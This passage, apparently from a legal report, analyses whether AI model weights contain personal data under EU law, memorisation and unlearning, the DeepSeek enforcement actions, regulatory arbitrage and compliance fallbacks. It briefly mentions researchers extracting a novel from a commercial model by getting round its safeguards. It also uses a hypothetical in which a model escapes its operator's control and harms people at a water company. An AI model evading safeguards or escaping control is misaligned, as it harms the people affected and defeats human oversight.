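The company can delete the 20,000 letters, but the fine-tuned model remains. If its weights contain personal data, the company is still storing patient information in Virginia. Otherwise, deleting the letters and logs is enough.

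The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection took the second view in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024), basing the argument on how these models process text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are usually shorter than words, and turns each token into a number. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". During training, the model learns which tokens tend to follow which others. The commissioner argued that the weights record language patterns, such as "ller" often following "Mü", but no information about a woman named Mia Müller.

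It contrasted tokens with identifiers that the Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers. These identifiers point to a particular person or their property, whereas a token such as "ller" does not.

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection knew that researchers had extracted training data from models. But under the court's case law, information is personal only if someone can identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. According to the commissioner, an attack on a model takes expertise and time. The attacker also needs the original training data to check whether an answer is real or invented, and developers rarely publish that data.

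If Hamburg is right, a patient can demand that the company erase her data from prompts and outputs, but not from the model. The hospital would also be allowed to use a model that was trained unlawfully, though the developer would remain responsible for the training.

Five months later, in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB told regulators to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract data about people in the training material directly from it is insignificant, and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident, is insignificant too. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including people who get hold of the model without permission.

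The EDPB also pointed out that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. This weakens Hamburg's argument about tokens. Hamburg had already argued that a model differs from an encrypted file because no key restores all of the training data. That is true, but it doesn't protect a patient whose letter the model reproduces in full.

### What the 2025 ruling adds

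The Court of Justice clarified the definition of personal data on 4 September 2025, though it has not ruled on model weights. The case began after the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, with codes instead of names. The European Data Protection Supervisor found that the agency should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data.

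According to *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), a CJEU press release, pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone. Comments may be personal data for the agency that collected them, which can link each one to its author, but not for a recipient that can't. The agency still had to tell commenters about the recipient, because that duty depends on what the agency knew when it collected the comments. The court sent the case back to the General Court.

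The dispute concerned a regulation for EU institutions, but its definition of personal data is identical to the GDPR's, according to the law firm Baker Botts' article *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*. A case note in *Global Privacy Law Review*, *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, says the judgment explicitly confirms a "relative" approach, in which whether data is personal depends on who holds it.

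Applied to AI, the ruling means that the same weights could be personal data for a developer that has the training files but not for a company that has only the model. Suppose the hospital had replaced patients' names with codes before fine-tuning and kept the list matching codes to names in France. If nothing else in the letters revealed who the patients were, the US company could argue that it held no personal data. The ruling would help the company much less if the letters contained names, because a model that reproduces a patient's name next to her diagnosis identifies her to anyone who reads the output, even without the list.

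The judgment also took a broad view of when information relates to a person. The court held that a personal opinion is necessarily linked to its author, so there is no need to examine the opinion's content, purpose or effects. That makes it harder to argue that a passage memorised by a model is only a pattern of language.

### How much models memorise

The EDPB's test depends on what people can extract from a model, so memorisation matters. According to *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025), most large language models memorise some of their training text word for word or nearly so, though the amount may be very small. In July 2025, Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) also stated that these models can reproduce personal information verbatim, and opened a public consultation on the problem.

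The best measurements of memorisation come from tests on books. In 2025, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter novel, but that the models they tested had not memorised most books. In January 2026, Stanford researchers extracted nearly all of the same novel from a commercial model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after getting round its safeguards.

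A patient's letter might appear only once in a huge general dataset, so a model is much less likely to reproduce it than a famous novel that appears many times. Fine-tuning is riskier because the model may go through a small set of letters several times. Hamburg's own paper acknowledged that fine-tuned models occasionally reproduce training data.

In November 2025, a Munich court reached a conclusion close to the EDPB's in a copyright case. It held that OpenAI's models contained certain song lyrics, because simple prompts could make the models output them. OpenAI had argued that its models store no particular texts and only reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole. Copyright law has its own tests, so the judgment does not decide what counts as personal data, but it shows that a German court has accepted that weights can contain a text.

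The EDPB's approach fits this evidence better than Hamburg's. But it creates uncertainty, because a model that seems anonymous today may fail the test when someone publishes a better attack. The EDPB also expects organisations that use other people's models to check where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. *Do LLMs actually store data?*, an article by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, warns that checking the training would take considerable effort.

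### Why a model can't give data back

In a database, each patient's record has a known location, so the company can send a copy to the hospital, delete the original and wait for the backups to expire.

During training, software shows the model some text, measures how badly the model predicted it, and slightly adjusts a very large number of weights. Each adjustment starts from the weights left by the previous one. After many rounds, each document's influence is spread across a great many weights and mixed with small influences from many other documents. The company can't subtract one document's influence afterwards, because every later adjustment would have been slightly different without that document.

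The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's *Jahresbericht 2025* warns that removing one person's data from a language model may require deleting the whole model or retraining it with "machine unlearning". If the developer has published the weights, every copy would also have to be deleted or retrained. The Berlin authority therefore insists that developers respect an objection made before training starts, even if they later change their training plans.

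### Which remedies work?

A regulator can order a developer to delete a model. The EDPB lists this among the possible measures, along with fines, temporary limits on processing and deletion of part or all of the training data. The regulator must consider whether the order is proportionate and whether a milder measure, such as retraining, would solve the problem.

In January 2025, in a case about data transfers, South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the Chinese payment company Alipay to destroy a customer-scoring model. Kakao Pay, a Korean payment company, had sent Alipay the data of about 40 million users without their consent. Destroying the model was practical because it served one purpose and Alipay controlled it. The same order would achieve much less against a model that thousands of people had downloaded.

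It is less clear when EU regulators could order a model deleted for a breach of the transfer rules. The EDPB's discussion of unlawfully trained models concerns developers that had no legal ground for using the data. The hospital, by contrast, had a ground for using the letters and would have lost only its basis for sending them to Virginia. Regulators could still use their general enforcement powers under the GDPR, but they would have to explain why stopping the transfers and deleting the files was not enough.

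Retraining without the disputed data is the most reliable remedy short of abandoning the model. The company can afford to do this for the hospital's fine-tuned version, because it can delete that version and start again from the general model. Retraining the general model itself costs far more. Christakis and Raj (2026) report in *DeepSeek One Year Later* that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said training one of its models cost $5.6 million, while Western competitors typically invested hundreds of millions.

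Output filters, which block answers that contain personal data, are much cheaper. The EDPB accepts them as a way to reduce risk, and they might stop a doctor from accidentally seeing another patient's diagnosis. But the information stays in the weights, and anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the filter. The extraction from Claude 3.7 Sonnet also shows that users can sometimes defeat a commercial service's safeguards.

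Unlearning is meant to make a trained model forget selected material without retraining it from scratch. A common method trains the model to make worse predictions on the text it should forget while keeping its performance on other text. It is hard to show that the information is gone, because the model may only have stopped producing it in response to ordinary questions.

In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested methods for removing specific knowledge from a model while preserving its other abilities. On average, the models still retained 21% of the targeted knowledge. When the researchers rounded the models' weights to four bits each, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. The methods had changed the weights so little that rounding erased most of the change.

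Newer methods may pass this test, but a developer that relies on unlearning should show that the data stays hidden after compression, further training and attacks. Without that evidence, unlearning is a reasonable extra precaution but a poor substitute for retraining when the data includes medical records.

### DeepSeek in Italy and Berlin

European regulators applied these rules to an AI service soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The company stored users' data in China, for which the EU has no adequacy decision, so the case resembles what US providers would face without the DPF.

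Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores and was not subject to the GDPR. The Garante found that the website still worked for registered users in Italy. On 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy.

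The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) cites several breaches, including a vague, English-only privacy policy and the lack of an EU representative. It treats storage in China as a breach of Article 32, which requires companies to keep data secure, and does not rely on the transfer rules in Chapter V.

DeepSeek added a European section to its privacy policy in February 2025 and appointed an EU representative in late May, but according to Christakis and Raj, the ban was still in force a year after the order. OpenAI had faced a similar Italian ban on ChatGPT in 2023, but cooperated and got it lifted within weeks. Italy's competition authority did close its separate case against DeepSeek after the company agreed to inform users better about inaccurate answers, according to PYMNTS's *Italy Closes Antitrust Probe Into DeepSeek After AI Disclosure Commitments* (2026).

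The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) relied directly on transfer law, accusing DeepSeek of violating Article 46(1), the provision the Irish regulator had used against Meta. DeepSeek had not shown that data in China received protection equivalent to the EU's, and Chinese authorities had extensive rights of access. On 6 May 2025 the commissioner asked DeepSeek to stop the transfers, make them lawful or withdraw its apps from German stores.

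DeepSeek did none of these things, and it had no office in the EU. On 27 June the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection therefore reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The law required both companies to review the report but not to agree with it, and both refused to block the app. The Commissioner then announced that it would file a complaint with the companies and might later seek out-of-court dispute settlement. The app was still in both stores in January 2026.

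Christakis and Raj think Berlin used the wrong GDPR article, because the EDPB's guidelines do not treat direct collection from users as a transfer. DeepSeek's current privacy policy describes direct collection. The IAPP article quotes it as telling users that "we directly collect, process and store your Personal Data" in China. The rest of the GDPR still applies, so Italy's use of Article 32 is the safer choice.

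The Berlin authority could answer that DeepSeek was itself the exporter. It accused DeepSeek of passing the data on to Chinese processors, and under the same guidelines a foreign company subject to the GDPR can be an exporter. Sending a message from a phone in Berlin to DeepSeek would then not be a transfer, but DeepSeek would make one if it passed the message to a separate cloud company. The Dutch authority solved a similar problem in Uber's case by treating Uber's Dutch company as the exporter, an option the Berlin authority did not have.

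DeepSeek cooperated more in South Korea. The privacy regulator there found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts without their consent to Volcano Engine, a Chinese cloud company. DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February 2025 and blocked the transfers in April. It agreed to have the transferred data destroyed and resumed downloads on 28 April.

The Italian and Berlin actions covered DeepSeek's service but not its published model. Anyone can download R1's weights, so the French hospital could run the model on its own server without sending letters to China. Under the EDPB's opinion, the hospital would still have to consider whether DeepSeek had trained the model lawfully.

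## Can AI companies escape rules by moving?

AI companies can rarely escape a market's rules by moving if they still want its customers. The main AI laws cover models and services offered in a market, wherever the developer trained the model or keeps its servers. Moving can still change which regulator handles a case and which country's copyright law governs training. Arranging where or how an activity is done to get a lighter rule or regulator is called regulatory arbitrage.

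An AI company can try to escape rules by choosing its regulator, the country where it trains its models, the country where it hosts them, or the markets where it sells.

### Choosing a regulator

Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, a company that operates in several EU countries normally answers to one lead authority, the data protection authority of the country where it has its main establishment. For Meta, Google, Apple and many other US technology companies, that country is Ireland.

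Under the EDPB's *Opinion 04/2024 on the notion of main establishment of a controller* (2024), a European head office counts as a company's main establishment only if it decides why and how the company uses personal data and has the power to carry out those decisions. If the company makes those decisions outside the EU, it has no main establishment in the EU and cannot use the one-stop shop. The company must prove where it makes the decisions, and regulators can check its claim. The EDPB adds that the GDPR does not permit "forum shopping".

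Suppose a San Francisco developer has offices in Dublin and Paris. If the Dublin office only sells subscriptions, while managers in San Francisco choose which conversations to train on, every European authority whose residents are affected can open its own case. For example, the French authority fined Google €50 million in January 2019. Google argued that the Irish authority should lead the case, but the French authority found that Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions.

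OpenAI set up its European headquarters in Ireland while Italy's Garante was investigating ChatGPT. When the Garante finished in December 2024, it ruled on the earlier conduct itself and sent the file to the Irish regulator to deal with any conduct that was continuing. DeepSeek had no office in the EU, so the Italian and Berlin authorities could each act against it independently.

### Does Ireland protect the companies it supervises?

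The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If the lead does not accept any objections they raise, the EDPB settles the dispute, and the lead must follow its ruling. The EDPB's register, *Binding Decisions*, begins with an Irish draft about Twitter in November 2020. By the end of 2023 the EDPB had settled nine disputes of this kind, eight of them over Irish drafts.

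| Case | What Ireland proposed | What it imposed after the EDPB's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, data breach (2020) | Fine of $150,000 to $300,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, information for users (2021) | Fine of €30 million to €50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook and Instagram, advertising (2023) | Acceptance of Meta's legal basis for personalised ads | Finding that the basis was invalid; €390 million in total |
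| Meta, transfers to the US (2023) | Suspension without a fine | Suspension and €1.2 billion |

Ten authorities objected to the Irish regulator's drafts on Facebook and Instagram, according to Hill and Hunt (2023). The regulator then sued the EDPB in *Data Protection Commission v EDPB*, seeking to annul parts of three rulings, on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, that required it to investigate further. The General Court dismissed the case in January 2025.

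These disputes involve only cases that reached a draft decision. ICCL's *5 years GDPR crisis* (2023), a report by an Irish civil liberties group that campaigns for tougher enforcement, found that Ireland closed 83% of the cross-border complaints it received through "amicable resolution" instead of a full investigation. Eight large technology companies accounted for 87% of the complaints. Amicable resolution can suit someone who only wants a copy of their data, but when a practice affects millions of people, it leaves that practice largely unexamined.

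A company in Ireland also gains time. The Irish regulator opened its WhatsApp inquiry in December 2018 and issued its draft decision two years later. In February 2026, when the Court of Justice let WhatsApp challenge the EDPB directly, the General Court had still not considered whether WhatsApp broke the rules (CJEU, *GDPR*, 2026). A new EU regulation will set deadlines for cross-border investigations from April 2027, which should reduce this advantage.

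Open disputes between the authorities have stopped for now. Mondaq reports that the EDPB issued no binding decisions in 2025, for the second year running, although the number of one-stop-shop procedures rose from 982 to 1,299. The EDPB takes this as a sign of growing consensus. Ireland may have become stricter, or the other authorities may object less often. Ireland's €530 million fine on TikTok in 2025 went through without a dispute, which supports the first explanation.

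Ireland's lead role doesn't cover every privacy rule either. Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance* notes that France and Ireland issued nearly 90% of European data protection fines by value in 2025, and attributes this to the number of technology companies based there. The number of companies explains Ireland's share better than France's. Of the €486 million in French fines, €475 million came from two cookie cases against Google and the retailer Shein, which both run their European business from Ireland. Cookie rules come from a separate EU law, which has no one-stop shop.

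Developers of general-purpose AI models can't choose a national regulator under the AI Act, because the European Commission alone enforces the Act's rules for those models. They can still seek Irish supervision for their use of personal data.

### Choosing where to train

Copyright law is territorial, so a British court normally applies British law only to copying that happens in the United Kingdom. This helped Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, when Getty Images accused it of training the model on millions of photos taken from Getty's websites without permission.

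Getty could not show that the training had taken place in the UK, and it abandoned the training claim in closing submissions. In a follow-up ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the High Court formally dismissed the claim but recorded in its order that Getty had abandoned it, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided it. The case therefore does not establish that training on copyrighted photos is lawful in Britain.

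Another of Getty's arguments would have made the place of training much less important. British law forbids people to import or deal in an "infringing copy" if they know or have reason to believe it is one. If model weights were such a copy, a company could not avoid the law by training abroad and then bringing the model into Britain.

The High Court rejected this argument on 4 November 2025. Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, explains the reasoning:

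- An "article" in the statute can be intangible, so the rule can apply to software such as Stable Diffusion.
- An article is an infringing copy only if it has contained a copy of the work at some point, even temporarily.
- Stable Diffusion's weights never stored Getty's photos. They are the product of patterns that the model learned in training.

Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim because some generated images showed its watermarks. Stability AI was liable for those images regardless of where it had trained the model.

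The question about weights is still open. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 because no court had considered the point before and "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the Court of Appeal hearing, which took place in November 2026. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. A win for Getty would make it riskier to bring a foreign-trained model into Britain, but only if the weights had at some point held copies of protected works. A week after the High Court's ruling, the Munich court found that OpenAI's models did contain song lyrics. Each court may be right about the model it considered, because some models memorise far more than others.

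A developer that trains elsewhere is also subject to the law of the country it chooses. In the United States, developers rely on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Two trial judges accepted it in 2025 for training on books, but Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026) reports that an appeals court rejected it in September 2026. Thomson Reuters had sued an AI company for copying protected material to build its training data. The company's legal research tool competed with Thomson Reuters, so the ruling may not extend to a general chatbot. Japan is more permissive because its copyright law expressly allows copying for data analysis unless this unreasonably harms the copyright owner.

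### The EU's rule on training abroad

Whether the AI Act applies depends on where a company sells a model or where people use its output. The Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even without an office in Europe. If a developer builds its own model into a chatbot and offers the chatbot in the EU, the model normally counts as being on the EU market too.

Article 53 requires these developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. They must identify and respect copyright owners' formal refusals to let others mine their works for data. Recital 106 adds that the duty applies "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for training takes place. Otherwise, a developer could gain an advantage in Europe by training in a country with weaker copyright rules.

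The recital has less force than this wording suggests. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law, but the Court of Justice has held that they have no binding force of their own and can't override the articles. Lawyers can therefore read the duty in two ways:

- On the broad reading, a developer that copies a Paris newspaper's website in Virginia must respect the newspaper's refusal if it wants to sell the model in Europe. The recital supports this, and it serves the law's purpose.
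- On the narrow reading, EU copyright law doesn't apply to copying in Virginia, so a policy of complying with that law requires nothing there. Article 53 does not expressly extend copyright law beyond the EU.

The broad reading is more convincing, because the narrow one would leave Article 53 with little effect on developers that train abroad. But even on the broad reading, the duty is a condition of selling in Europe. The Commission could fine the developer for ignoring it, but the newspaper would not automatically be entitled to damages for copies made in Virginia.

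Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the Court of Justice has suggested Google could be liable when its Gemini model gives answers that infringe copyright. If the judges agree, training a model abroad will not protect a developer whose chatbot reproduces news articles in Europe.

### What triggers the California and New York laws?

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliated companies. A developer could move its headquarters and training computers to Texas and remain covered, because the law does not require either to be in California. However, California would need a sufficient connection with the company to enforce the law in court.

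New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A developer in San Francisco that offers its model to New Yorkers therefore falls under the Act.

States have some constitutional support for this approach. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs. The Justice Department's AI task force can still argue that a state AI law burdens trade between states too heavily, but it cannot defeat the law just by showing that it affects companies elsewhere.

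A developer is more likely to leave the scope of SB 53 by training more efficiently than by moving. If it never uses more than 10^26 operations on a model, the law doesn't apply, however capable its models are.

### Choosing where to host

Moving servers does even less to avoid AI rules. If a US developer serves a user in Munich, it has the same duties under the AI Act whether the model runs in Virginia, Frankfurt or Singapore. Server location also has little effect on most GDPR duties or on whether a US company must comply with US orders for data.

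The AI Act also covers outsourcing. Suppose the German employer sends its job applications to a contractor in Singapore, which ranks the candidates with its own AI system and returns a shortlist. The contractor sells no software in the EU, but the Act applies to it because the employer uses the system's output there. The recitals give this kind of arrangement as a reason for the rule.

Enforcement is harder than the legal scope implies. A German authority can inspect the employer's files but has little power over a contractor with no staff or property in Europe, as Berlin's authority found with DeepSeek. A small foreign provider may therefore escape enforcement, while a company with European offices, revenue and business customers has far more to lose.

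Where a company hosts can matter more for other laws, such as export controls like the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule.

### Keeping a product out of Europe

A company that doesn't offer a product in the EU generally avoids the EU's product rules, but it gives up sales there. Several large companies have held products back from the EU, usually for a few months.

| Product | First release elsewhere | EU release | Reason the company gave |
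|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Talks with privacy regulators |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | Europe's complex regulatory system |
| Llama 3.2 models that can read images | September 2024 | Licence excluded developers based in the EU | "Unpredictable" regulation |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
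| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | No specific law |
| Live translation on Apple's AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | Digital Markets Act |

The companies mostly blamed privacy and competition law, not the AI Act. Apple said that the Digital Markets Act's requirement that the largest platforms open some of their functions to competitors could compromise users' privacy and security. In June 2024, the Irish privacy regulator asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' public posts, and Meta replied that without local data it could offer Europeans only a "second-rate experience".

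We should treat these explanations with some caution, because a company that wants looser rules benefits from blaming the existing ones for a delay. OpenAI also held Sora back from the UK and Switzerland, which are outside the EU, so EU law can't be the whole explanation. Still, regulators' questions clearly caused some of the delays. Google postponed Bard after the Irish regulator said it had not received the privacy assessment it needed.

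Meta's Llama licence shows how withholding a model from the EU can pass a duty on to another company. The licence excluded developers based in the EU but not people who used a finished product containing the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product for the EU market, the second company counts as the model's provider. A small software firm could then have to document a model it did not train.

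### Do strict rules spread or drive companies away?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) that strict EU rules often become global standards. Companies don't want to lose such a large market, and it can cost less to make one product that meets the strictest rules than to make several versions. The argument applies only if a company can't easily separate its European business from the rest.

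Rules about how companies build AI are more likely to spread across borders than rules about how people use it. Training a second model for Europe would be very expensive, so rules about training data or testing are likely to affect the model that everyone uses. When California makes a developer publish a safety framework, people in Munich can read it too. But a company can switch off a feature in one country at little cost, as Apple did with live translation.

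Companies responded to the GDPR both by extending its protections and by limiting its reach. In May 2018, Microsoft extended the main GDPR rights to its consumer customers worldwide. That spring, Facebook moved the contracts of about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish company to its US company. These users lost the GDPR protection that came with the Irish contract. Facebook did not have to move any servers, because it could choose which of its companies signed the contract. It could not remove GDPR protection from its EU users this way.

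There is little direct evidence that AI rules have made developers relocate, and a threat to leave made during negotiations is weak evidence of what a company will do. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later, he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI has since opened offices in Dublin, Paris and other European cities.

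Research on the GDPR gives better evidence that strict rules can reduce activity. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and estimates that the regulation led about a third of the available apps to leave, after which the number of new apps fell by half. These developers stopped offering apps or never started, which is different from moving abroad. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users.

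The study suggests that lawmakers who worry about relocation should look at small firms as well as large ones. A large developer can pay for compliance or delay a launch by five months. A start-up with one product may never enter the European market, and because it has no office there to close, nobody would record its absence as a relocation.

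## What kind of compliance programme survives a reversal?

A compliance programme survives a reversal if the company knows which of its activities depend on the lost rule and has already prepared another legal basis, region or supplier for them. This preparation costs money every year, even if the reversal never comes. Almost any company can afford a signed fallback contract, but a second AI model on standby makes sense mainly for companies that would lose a lot by switching in a hurry.

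Suppose the German employer buys its recruitment software from a small company in Hanover. The software sends each applicant's CV to a US company's language model in Virginia, which compares the CV with the job description and suggests a ranking. The Hanover company sells a high-risk system under the AI Act and relies on the DPF for its transfers, but has never trained a large model.

### An inventory by activity

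The Hanover company should list its activities as well as its vendors, because one vendor may receive different data on different legal bases. For each activity, it should record the rule that the activity depends on, the event that could remove that rule, and the fallback.

| Activity | Depends on | What could change it | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking CVs with a US model | The DPF and the vendor's certification | A court ruling, or a lapse in the certification | Signed SCCs; a second model in Frankfurt |
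| Testing for bias with data on ethnic origin | The AI Act's exception for bias detection | A Court of Justice ruling | Applicants' explicit consent |
| Using a harmonised standard to show compliance | The standard's listing in the Official Journal | The Commission withdraws the listing | The company's own evidence |
| Selling to employers in Colorado | No permission needed, but duties apply from January 2027 | Repeal, delay or preemption | None needed; keep the documents |

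If Colorado repealed its law again, the company could keep selling there. The other activities need a fallback because they depend on a permission or a legal presumption that the company could lose overnight.

Vendors publish some of the information. OpenAI lists the purpose and locations of each subcontractor for its advertising tools. The locations for Microsoft's cloud span 23 countries. The vendor's contract also names the company the customer is dealing with. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), customers based in the European Economic Area or Switzerland contract with OpenAI's Irish company. If the Irish company then passes the data to the United States, the customer still needs to know the legal basis for that transfer.

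### A fallback that is already signed

Stripe, a US payments company, uses a contract clause that switches to another transfer mechanism if the first one fails. Under the *Data Transfers Addendum*, Stripe's US company relies on the DPF to receive Europeans' data. If Stripe's certification "is withdrawn, terminated, revoked, or otherwise invalidated", Stripe must tell the customer without undue delay, and an alternative mechanism applies. The addendum already contains the 2021 SCCs, according to Stripe's *Data Processing Agreement* page, so the customer doesn't have to negotiate them after a ruling.

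The weakness is in the trigger. The clause refers to Stripe's own certification, but the Court of Justice would annul the Commission's adequacy decision. Stripe could then remain certified in the United States under a framework that no longer had any effect in EU law. A court might well read "otherwise invalidated" broadly enough to cover this, but a company can avoid the argument by naming both events. In plain words, the Hanover company's clause could provide that:

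- The transfer relies on the DPF as long as the adequacy decision is in force and the US vendor is certified.
- If either condition ends for any reason, the attached SCCs apply from that moment without a new signature.
- The vendor reports any change in its certification within one working day.
- The Hanover company may suspend the transfer, without paying a penalty, while it checks its transfer impact assessment.

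In OpenAI's *Ad Tools DPA*, by contrast, OpenAI Ireland promises to use "a valid transfer mechanism" when it sends data on to countries without adequate protection. This wording can't become outdated, because it names no framework. But customers can't tell from it which mechanism OpenAI would use next or whether that mechanism is ready, so those that depend on the service should ask.

Besides signing the SCCs, the parties have to fill in the annexes, which describe the data, the security measures and the subcontractors. The Hanover company also needs a current transfer impact assessment. It should keep each transfer mechanism in force until the next one takes effect, which Uber failed to do in August 2021.

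### Changing region or model supplier

If SCCs can't make the transfer lawful, the Hanover company has to change where or how it processes the CVs. It could ask its vendor to run the same model in Frankfurt, but that would end the transfer only if nobody outside Europe could access the CVs. The US vendor would also still have to obey US orders. Running a model with downloadable weights on a European company's servers would avoid most of that exposure.

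Engineers can redirect the CVs to another model in minutes, but it takes much longer to find out whether that model does the job properly. Models respond differently to the same instructions. A prompt that makes one model ignore applicants' ages may not work on another. To switch quickly, the company needs several things in advance:

- its own copies of its prompts, settings and fine-tuning material, because it usually can't take the fine-tuned weights away from a vendor that keeps its model private
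- a test set, such as 500 past applications with recruiters' assessments, on which it can compare the two models' rankings and check them for bias
- software in which the choice of model is a setting
- a contract that reserves capacity, since many other customers may be looking for European servers in the same week.

It should repeat the test every few months, because vendors change and retire their models.

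Two suppliers may also depend on the same cloud provider. If the Hanover company replaces an OpenAI model on Microsoft's Azure with a Mistral model on Azure, it switches to a French model developer but keeps the same American cloud provider.

Under the AI Act, however, changing a high-risk system can require a new assessment if the change affects the system's compliance and the supplier did not plan for it in the original assessment. The Hanover company should therefore assess both models from the start. If it sells its system before December 2027 to stay outside the high-risk rules, changing the model later might count as a significant design change and end that exemption.

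### One incident process for several laws

A control is most likely to outlast a law if it addresses a risk that remains when the law changes. Colorado has replaced its AI Act, but a recruitment system can still rank women unfairly, and a bias test still helps the Hanover company comply with European discrimination law. A form that only repeats the repealed Act's wording is now useless.

Incident reporting is a good example for the US company that developed the language model, because harm from the model needs a quick response whichever laws are in force. The reporting deadlines come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers of general-purpose models can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act.

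| Incident | SB 53 | RAISE, from January 2027 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days* | 72 hours* | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 15 days* | 72 hours* | 5 days |
| Death | 15 days* | 72 hours* | 10 days |
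| Serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights | 15 days* | 72 hours* | 15 days |

*Only if the event meets the state's definition of a critical safety incident.

New York's 72-hour deadline is the strictest general one, but a process built around it would be too slow for critical infrastructure, where the EU code allows only two days, and for immediate danger to people, where both states require a warning within 24 hours.

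The rules also define reportable incidents differently. If a model's weights are stolen and nobody is hurt, the EU code gives the developer five days to report the theft. The states' rule covers stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. A common process therefore needs the broadest definition as well as the shortest deadline.

Suppose that at 10 a.m. on a Monday, the developer learns that its model escaped its operator's control at a water company, wrecked the pumps and made two people ill. If others are still in danger, the developer must alert a suitable authority by 10 a.m. on Tuesday. Its report to the EU is due on Wednesday and its report to New York by 10 a.m. on Thursday, while California allows 15 days. One process can meet all these deadlines:

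1. Staff record when they first had good reason to suspect the model. New York's 72 hours can start then, before any investigation is complete.
2. The person on call decides within hours whether anyone is in immediate danger and, if so, contacts the emergency services or another suitable authority.
3. Within 36 hours, the team writes one factual account of the dates, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role and the response. The EU code asks for all of this. For the states, the team adds why the event qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.
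4. Lawyers check the account against a current list of laws and send it only to the authorities that must receive it.
5. The team updates the EU report at least every four weeks, sends a final version with the root cause within 60 days of resolving the incident, and keeps the records for at least five years.

A developer can report quickly without being certain. Both states accept amended reports, and a developer that has signed the EU code can state what it does not yet know.

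If a court found that federal law preempts RAISE, the developer would remove New York from the list in step 4 and keep the rest. If Congress created a federal reporting duty, either state could accept equivalent federal rules in place of its own. A developer using that option in New York would still have to send the state a copy of each federal report.

Published frameworks suggest that large developers already work in roughly this way. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), released in May, serves as both the framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary for the EU code. OpenAI defines safety incidents broadly for its own response, then checks which laws require a report. It promises to meet "the required deadlines" but does not give them in hours, and a company would have to practise to find out whether its staff could meet them at a weekend.

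Mapping has become easier because the states have copied each other. New York rewrote RAISE in March 2026, before it took effect, to bring it closer to California's law. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), Illinois then generally took the stricter version where the two differed, and the three laws arguably form a de facto national standard. The claim of a national standard is convincing for disclosure, since a framework published for one state is visible in all of them. But one federal statute could preempt all three laws, so a developer that follows only the state rules has less protection against a reversal than the number of laws suggests.

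### Events that trigger action

The company should decide in advance which events require action, what it will do and who is responsible. Otherwise its staff may spend the first week after a ruling deciding whether it matters. The Hanover company's list might begin like this:

| Event | Action |
|---|---|
| An Advocate General gives an opinion in Latombe's appeal | Update the assessment and test the second model, whatever the opinion recommends |
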